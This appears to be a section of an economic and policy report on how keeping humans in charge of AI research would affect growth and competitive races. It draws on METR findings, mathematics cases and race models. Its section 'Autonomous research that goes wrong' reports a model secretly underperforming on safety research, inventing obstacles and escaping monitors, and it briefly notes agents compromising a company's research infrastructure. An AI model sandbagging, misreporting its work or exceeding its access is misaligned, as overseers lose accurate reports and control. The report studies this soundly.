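The growth models disagree mainly about how much research AI can take over and how much the work left to people slows the rest. By late 2026, there was some evidence on both questions from AI companies and mathematics.

No study appears to have compared the same research with and without human direction. Some evidence shows how fast research goes with people in charge, and other evidence, usually from different problems, shows what AI can do on its own. Any estimate of the lost growth has to combine the two.

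### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In their model, the software feedback loop described earlier can sustain its own acceleration if:

**return on research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1**

Each term is an elasticity, which here means the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. (The elasticity of substitution used earlier is a different measure.)

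The first term is the return on software research from the previous section, which Cunningham and colleagues set at one because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third term, they measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Past models scored about 0.065 points higher for each 1% increase in training computation, and they assume that 1% better algorithms have the same effect.

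These two values determine how large the second term must be. Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and raises research effort by 15%. Algorithms then become 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point (15 × 0.065), so the first gain has produced another of about the same size. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. To reach the threshold, it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

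The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI helped software engineers at all. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

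At 9%, each point leads to only about 0.59 of another, so the loop cannot keep accelerating by itself, but it still amplifies progress from other sources. For example, one extra point from a larger training run would eventually become about 2.4 points (1 ÷ (1 − 0.59)).

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, criticised its sample size and framing, and warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Researchers' time is also only part of research effort. If it counts for half and computing power for the rest, making researchers four times as productive only doubles research effort, an average gain of 4.4% per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising.

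The threshold is also uncertain. Some of the estimates they collect have algorithmic efficiency growing as much as tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the first term would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to 23%. The loop could therefore be well short of sustaining itself or already past that point.

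### How human approval would weaken the loop

A rule requiring people to choose the questions and approve the next step would reduce the second elasticity. A better model would still do its own share of the work faster, but it could not take over the work reserved for people.

In the ten-week project described earlier, the work takes eight weeks and human decisions take two. Suppose one more ECI point makes AI 20% faster at the work. The project then takes 8.7 weeks, so research speeds up by 15%, just enough to reach the threshold. Once AI is eight times faster than people, the work takes one week of a three-week project, and another point speeds up research by 6%. At 80 times faster, another point speeds it up by less than 1%. If AI also made the decisions, and improved at them equally quickly, every point would speed up research by 20%.

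The rule would therefore weaken the loop only a little at first and almost stop it later, as the reserved-task formula also implies.

About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A company with a queue of approved experiments could keep its chips busy while people studied the latest results and decided what to approve next. Approval would then delay each line of research without reducing the total number of experiments. The delay would matter most where each experiment depends on the one before.

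The loop could also weaken without a rule requiring human direction. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may lack research "taste", in which case human judgement would remain a bottleneck. AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that matter. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one free only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. A rule that kept people in charge of architecture research might slow progress only a little, because people would still be doing much of that research even without it.

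### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

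The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

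METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

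The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used METR's figures to estimate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*), so its estimate does not independently confirm METR's. Attributing 80% of a doubling in speed to AI on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). METR said it would not be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation turns that range into 1.2 to 2.4.

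In the group's earlier method, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) started from the speed-up that AI gives individual software engineers. They subtracted one from it, estimated how long the remainder takes to double, and extended that trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the November update, all the forecasters expect a further milestone in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, when a leading company would prefer AI researchers working alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. If they are right, the growth lost under a rule that keeps people in charge could start rising steeply within about a year.

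People were still leading Anthropic's research while it accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites one extrapolation of the company's data in which Claude takes the lead only by mid-2027. The doubling is therefore evidence that human-directed research can speed up a great deal, but it doesn't show how much faster autonomous research would be. It also doesn't prove that the acceleration sustains itself, because the weaker loop implied by the 9% estimate could eventually produce a doubling too.

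### How much faster the researchers work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers much more than it sped up overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. AI ability depends on both algorithms and computing power. If only algorithms are improving faster than before, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
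2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, and computing power grows as before, researchers must get four to nine times as much done (2² to 3²).
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the necessary speed-up keeps growing. After several months it may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, which fits the tenfold figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff reports have the same problems as surveys and the tenfold figure depends on a simple model with assumed weights.

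If the tenfold figure is right, the steps that AI does not speed up took at most a tenth of researchers' time before AI. If a rule required people to do a fifth of the work researchers did before AI, at the old speed, the gain would be at most fivefold. Anthropic's overall pace would then fall from about 2.1 times the old rate to 1.6, assuming that algorithms and computing power each contributed half of the original pace, and before allowing for diminishing returns. A rule that reserved only the decisions people already make would not slow Anthropic yet, but it would prevent some later gains.

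### Whether AI could make the decisions itself

The loss from such a rule also depends on how well AI could choose what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues cite an assessment by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic that compared AI and human researchers on decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

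If those decisions are typical, people who insisted on their own choices would make research worse as well as slower. They could avoid most of that loss by usually accepting the AI's suggestion. They might do better than the AI alone, since its suggestion was no better than the human choice in about a third of cases, but only if they could recognise those cases.

METR found that models showed much weaker judgement on more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy to do for code and mathematics but hard for choosing a new research direction, because nobody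 can quickly tell whether the choice was good.

These results are compatible with the 64% figure. Choosing the next step in an existing project is a narrower problem than inventing a test that experts would want to use. Letting current AI choose the next step may therefore help more than letting it choose the question. A rule that required people to choose the questions but let AI run each project to the end might slow research very little at present.

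AI can also complete much longer tasks between approvals than before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports new results for METR's time horizon, the measure of task length described earlier. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If a person approves the result of each task, one approval now covers as much work as 27 approvals did then. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's current rate, one approval would cover about 270 hours of work a year later.

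The saving is smaller in practice because a model fails half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon. The person doesn't have to see these failures if a program can check the answers. Otherwise somebody has to find them, and reviewing 27 hours of work takes longer than reviewing one hour of it.

### Mathematics with little direction and with much

Mathematicians can let AI work unsupervised for long periods because a computer can check the finished proof if it is written in a suitable formal language.

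In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them with almost no human direction after the initial prompt.

Step-by-step approval would have been very inefficient here. If a mathematician had spent only ten minutes directing each of 4,000 attempts, it would have taken almost 17 working weeks, including 15 on problems where the model made no progress. But the experiment would still comply with a rule that humans must direct each step if each problem counted as one step, because people chose the problems. The experiment shows how little supervision AI needs to solve a given problem, but it didn't test how well AI would choose problems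 itself.

Some of the human work came after the release. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The other 400 or so need human readers. One person would take more than three years to read them at two working days each, which is a guess and probably too low for difficult papers.

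People also contributed after the discovery in another case. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One of the problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time needed grows essentially with the square of the list's length, but the new method reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it.

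Their work made the result better and easier for others to use, but it did not delay the discovery. A rule requiring human approval before publication would have allowed the same division of labour, but one requiring approval of each step in the proof might have delayed the discovery, or prevented it if people had rejected a step that looked unpromising.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project with much more human direction. Staff at Axiom Math, an AI company, directed dozens of AI agents that turned the classification of finite simple groups into a form that a computer can check. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

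The project took 24 days, so human direction cannot have delayed it by more than that. Without direction it might have taken longer, since dozens of agents have to divide up the proof and agree on definitions. The agents also had a published proof to follow, which made the work easier for people to plan than a search for something new would be.

None of these cases includes the hours people spent on direction, and the tasks are too different to show which approach is faster. But they suggest that direction delays mathematics little when people set a large task and check the result, and could delay it a great deal when they approve every step. People would probably limit the pace if AI began choosing its own follow-up questions, because each new theorem can raise several new questions.

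### Science where testing is slow

In other sciences, testing an idea takes much longer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how long it takes to find out that an idea is wrong. A proof checker in mathematics can respond within seconds. Simulating a new material takes hours and only estimates whether it would be stable, and making the material can take months. As with the cell cultures described earlier, human approval would add little to the total time.

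Bisht and colleagues also argue that people still make the most important decisions. AI systems have proposed a drug for an eye disease and millions of possible crystal structures, but people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. In the search for better battery materials, for example, a system can look for high conductivity if asked, but scientists have to judge whether conductivity, durability or ease of manufacture is currently the main obstacle.

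Their own experiment suggests another benefit of human direction. They asked 12 leading models from four developers for scientific hypotheses, and the models tended to converge on similar ideas. A thousand copies of an AI researcher may therefore explore far fewer than a thousand possibilities, and people could widen the search by assigning them different directions. This is the crowding problem from the growth models, caused here by the similarity of the ideas.

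However, human choice does not guarantee variety. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption narrowed the range of topics by 4.6%. Scientists may be choosing questions that suit their tools. The argument also does not cover every field, since Bisht and colleagues accept that autonomous discovery is more practical in mathematics.

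Scientists' reports suggest that as work on ideas gets faster, testing increasingly limits research. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, enough for about 20% more work in a 40-hour week (40 ÷ 33 ≈ 1.21). But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, later ones such as testing and checking become the constraint.

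An autonomous AI that proposes more hypotheses would add little for a scientist with a growing backlog of untested ones. An AI that also ran the tests could help a lot if the laboratory had robots and enough equipment. Otherwise, the backlog would limit autonomous and human-directed research alike, and keeping humans in charge would slow growth only a little. A longer backlog could also mean that AI produces many ideas that aren't worth testing, which would make choosing among them more important.

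### Autonomous research that goes wrong

Comparisons of speed usually assume that autonomous researchers do their work properly, but they don't always. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

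OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and 16% in the others, so the safety label reduced its output by more than a third. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right.

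A hidden failure can set research back more than a refusal. If a model abandons a method that works and reports that the method failed, researchers may drop it and plan later experiments around a false result. Such errors add up when nobody checks the intermediate steps.

Suppose a project has ten steps of one day each, and each step has a 10% chance of an error that ruins everything after it. If people check only the final result and start again whenever it is wrong, the project takes 29 days on average, because all ten steps succeed only 35% of the time. If a person spends half a day checking each step and catches every error, the project takes 17 days. The human checks save time even though they make each step 50% longer. With a 1% chance of error, the project takes 11 days without the checks and 15 with them. The two approaches take the same time when the chance of error is about 4%.

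Better AI could reduce the error rate below that point, and automatic checks could replace people where software can test whether a result is good. People also miss errors. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance, and a person approving the next step might have believed the invented obstacles too. OpenAI could measure the problem because it compared the same kind of work under two descriptions, which a supervisor of ordinary research can rarely do.

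The result is therefore also a warning about human-directed research in which AI does most of the work and people rely on its reports. It affects some kinds of research more than others. For example, a company that delegated all its research to a model like GPT-6 Astra could find its models improving on schedule while its safety research fell behind.

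## Would the gap push companies and states towards autonomous researchers?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards autonomous AI researchers, although people still direct the work at both companies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it reached the first goal on time. It uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

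According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system could also set its own research questions. A direction rule would allow the intern but not a researcher that set its own questions. OpenAI says the researcher would work under human supervision, which could mean anything from approving each experiment to reading a monthly summary.

By mid-August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day OpenAI's research staff worked. Before June, they had worked fewer hours in total than the staff. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale up a system, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. A person also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

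Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a similar division of labour in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They expect the human role to narrow at each stage, from writing code to reviewing it and from running experiments to choosing them. In one test, Anthropic had Claude agents investigate how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of a measured performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

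By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

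A company that dropped human direction today would probably make some of its research worse, so Anthropic still has a practical reason to keep people in charge. Claude's 64% success rate in choosing what to do next, described earlier, comes from moments when the human researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better in only about 20% of them.

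### Speed, cost, rivals and investors

Companies have several reasons to automate research, and only some of them depend on competition.

Speed is one reason companies might move towards autonomous researchers. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck because AI writes code faster than people can check it. OpenAI also sees a safety benefit in speed, because it hopes automated research will help make AI safe and build defences against dangerous systems.

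Cost is a more mixed motive for making research autonomous. The 800 hours of agent work at Anthropic used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour, which is cheap for research. But the median OpenAI researcher by agent use now uses more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the top tenth each use more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a person. For now, agents seem to add to the cost of employing researchers rather than replace researchers.

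A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Favaro and Clark write that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a chance to decide what to do. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The evidence about investors is less direct. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion while urging an industry-wide pause. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese developer Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. Investors who pay such prices expect rapid progress, and a company that promised less might struggle to raise money. But a highly valued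 company can also more easily afford a delay.

If a rule covered every company, none would have to fear falling behind competitors by obeying it. Companies would still have reasons to lobby against the rule, because it would slow their research and raise its cost.

OpenAI has already accepted a short delay on its own. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, it paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, new security limits cut the computing power used by its Astra-class models by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and this offset about 85% of the fall. A restriction on one kind of system can therefore redirect research without slowing it much.

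### Why rivals take fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

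A team that wins without causing a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, so losing is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses:

**safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)**, up to a maximum of 1

Teams are less careful when they have more rivals. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added danger matters only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two equal teams and a fifth of the time with five.

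The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 2, so the most capable team's advantage is twice what any team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
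| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, because if it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know they are so close have less reason to take that risk.

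If the precaution is human approval of each research step, companies would be most likely to drop it when many of them are close together in the race. The real pressure is weaker than in the model, where each team chooses its level of safety only once, the most capable team is certain to win if precautions are equal, and teams can't respond to one another during the race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a version with two states. The state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% of the time if decisiveness is 10.

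Luck changes the conclusion about whether information makes a race more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. AI research probably involves a good deal of luck, but nobody has measured how decisive it is.

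### When rivals might slow down anyway

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profits by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If both companies race, their profits grow about 5% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, they grow 2.5%. Racing together therefore gains each company only 2.5 percentage points a year, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the risk:

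- **Below 2.5% a year**, the companies race, because the extra profit outweighs the risk.
- **Between 2.5% and 15%**, they may race or hold back together. Both would prefer to hold back, but neither wants to do so alone.
- **Above 15%**, racing forever no longer makes sense even against a rival that always races. A leader does better by slowing down for a while, although it gives up 15 points of profit growth meanwhile.

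If safety research ran at 80% of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 1% and 6%, because the companies would lose less by waiting for it.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A company that can hide its progress for six months can race and build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the time that progress stays hidden. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information makes restraint harder, because teams can use it to decide how much safety to give up but cannot react to one another's moves during the race.

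*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a shared disaster would harm a company equally whether it waits or deploys its AI, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. That follows if a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but not if one company's restraint leads others to slow down or delays the danger long enough for safety research to catch up. The disagreement is largely about whether rivals would respond to such restraint.

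### How much slowdown a leader can afford

A simpler calculation shows what a leader could give up with no cooperation at all. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, and its goal is T months of unrestricted work away. A rival working at the same speed arrives after T + L months. If human direction slows the leader by a fraction p, the leader needs T ÷ (1 − p) months. It still arrives no later than the rival if:

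**p ≤ L ÷ (T + L)**

With a lead of four months in a 24-month race, the largest affordable slowdown is 14% (4 ÷ 28).

In the earlier reserved-task example, a law that kept 10% of research tasks for people slowed research by 8% when AI was three times better than people at the other tasks. The leader would then need about 26 months and still finish two months before its rival. The loss rose to 14% when AI was five times better, and it approached 50% as AI improved further. With a 50% loss, the leader would need 48 months and finish 20 months after its rival.

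| Lead | Largest slowdown in a 24-month race | AI's advantage at which the law costs that much | Largest slowdown in a 12-month race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8% | 2.8 times | 14% |
| 4 months | 14% | 5 times | 25% |
| 8 months | 25% | 11 times | 40% |
| 24 months | 50% | No limit | 67% |

Estimates in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter article about AI policy, suggest that giving up automated researchers altogether could easily exceed these limits. If automated researchers raised the yearly gains in AI efficiency by 20%, doubled them or multiplied them by ten, doing without them would mean 17%, 50% or 90% less progress. Even a 17% loss is too much for a company with a four-month lead and 24 months to go. These figures cover only better algorithms, so a company that kept buying chips would lose less of its overall pace.

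The formula allows a tie, so it overstates how much the leader can slow down and still win. A leader that wants to finish two months ahead can accept a slowdown of only 8%. A company that is already behind can't slow down at all if it hopes to win by its own efforts.

If the race has no finish line, the rival eventually overtakes any leader that is permanently slower. The rival closes a four-month lead in about four years if the leader is 8% slower, but in eight months if the leader is 50% slower.

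The closer a leading company is to the goal, the more it can slow down without being overtaken. With a four-month lead and four months of work left, it could work at half speed. A leader might therefore race at first and add human checks near the end, when its AI is most capable. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern, in which a leader sometimes races for a while before it waits for its rival. But this works only if the company knows how close it is to the goal.

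### The American lead over Chinese developers

The United States' most important lead is over China. That lead has shrunk from as much as five years to just a few months, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Estimates of the remaining gap range from almost nothing to nine months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier, and in tests of hacking ability it matched one released four months earlier.

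*Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026) said that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, had "all but erased" the American lead. That judgement relied partly on the model's high rank in a web design test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly less capable at hacking than the newest leading models. By late November, Chinese models risked falling up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which cites limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

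Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the delay. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing a Chinese model with the nearest weaker American model gives a different delay from comparing it with the nearest stronger one. Comparing the overall trends avoids this problem but can hide a sudden jump. All these tests cover only the models companies have released, while the race may depend on what they haven't released.

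With a lead of four to nine months and 24 months to go, the United States could slow its research by 14% to 27% before losing the lead. The example law would slow research by that much once AI was five to 13 times better than people at the tasks not reserved for them. American companies could therefore keep some human direction without losing the lead, but not under a rule that slowed research more and more as AI improved.

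The number of rivals makes even an agreement less secure. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese developers. An agreement with the strongest Chinese company would leave many others able to continue.

Public statements from both the US and China present AI as a contest. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its centre CAISI as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". After the Kimi K3 tests, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the country "continues to lead in frontier AI". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. These statements give little idea of how much risk either government would accept to stay ahead or catch up.

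### How small differences in growth add up

A state also has to consider the size of its economy, where differences in growth build up over many years. In the table, two economies start at the same size and the slower one grows 2.0% a year.

| How much faster the other economy grows | Its lead after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 1% | 2% | 4% |
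| 1 point | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 3.8 points | 20% | 44% | 108% |

RAND's average gap in annual growth between an economy with autonomous agents and one with assistive AI is 3.8 percentage points. After ten years, the slower economy would be about 31% smaller than its rival (1 − 1 ÷ 1.44), which a government would find hard to accept. But a gap of 0.2 points, close to what AI adds up to 2040 on Jones and Tonetti's slow path, would leave it only about 2% smaller after a decade, and other policies could easily matter more than that.

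A rule limited to research would create less pressure than the 44% lead suggests, because RAND's figure includes agents in ordinary jobs. The gap also stays small for the first 10 to 15 years in most of RAND's simulations. Pressure would come sooner if a government expected the later growth and feared it couldn't catch up.

### Economic and military advantage

A rival that can disable power grids or communications is dangerous even if its economy is no larger, while one that is only slightly richer is not necessarily a threat, and its growth may benefit its customers and trading partners. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that states care more about their relative power than about absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than misaligned AI. Each state then cuts safety to the minimum, even though all would be better off if none did.

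Military advantage could also come long before economic advantage, since an attacker needs only one weak link, as Charles Jones pointed out. Axios reported that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in April that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. A government willing to give up 0.2 points of growth might still refuse to be four months behind in hacking.

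*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference in a model of two states developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The value of being first, called the *winner's advantage*, ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. In the model, a safe win is worth 1 and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

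In a simplified example with these values, two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races while the other pauses has an 80% chance. The catastrophe happens only if the winner raced. If the winner's advantage is 1, racing is best for both states when a catastrophe is less than 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, and pausing is best for both when it is more than 7.5 times as bad. In between, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If the winner's advantage is only 0.5, the lower threshold falls from 1.5 to 0.25, so the states can pause together with much less fear of catastrophe.

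Both governments can tolerate a slower pace much more easily if they expect automated research to bring mainly medicines and faster growth than if they expect it to decide a war. A rule that exempted military research would avoid some of the pressure, but it would not cover the research where the race may be most dangerous.

Like Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to race when they are almost level. They think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving as fear of losing control grows. Companies' statements show some of that fear. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American companies supported slowing development to let safety research catch up, but their companies have continued to automate research.

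### Copying and the shortage of chips

A country that restricts autonomous research loses less if it can copy advances made elsewhere. If Chinese developers can stay about six months behind American ones, a country that gave up autonomous research could perhaps also stay a fixed distance behind instead of falling further back every year. Copying probably helps most in ordinary science, because published proofs and drug discoveries are easier to copy than the methods of secretive AI companies.

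The same copying makes restraint harder for the leader, because a follower that learns quickly from the leader can keep the lead short. Sharing might work better as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares its other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact's success depends on how far ahead the leader is.

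A follower may also be less reckless than the leader fears. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

A shortage of chips weakens the pressure in two ways. It limits how many AI researchers a company can run and how many experiments they can do, so an autonomous laboratory gains less over a human-directed one. It can also slow a rival. If limits on chip exports made Chinese research 20% slower than unrestricted American research, a four-month lead in a 24-month race would let the United States accept a slowdown of 31% instead of 14%. The slowdown from the example law would stay within that limit until AI was about 18 times better than people at the tasks not reserved for them.

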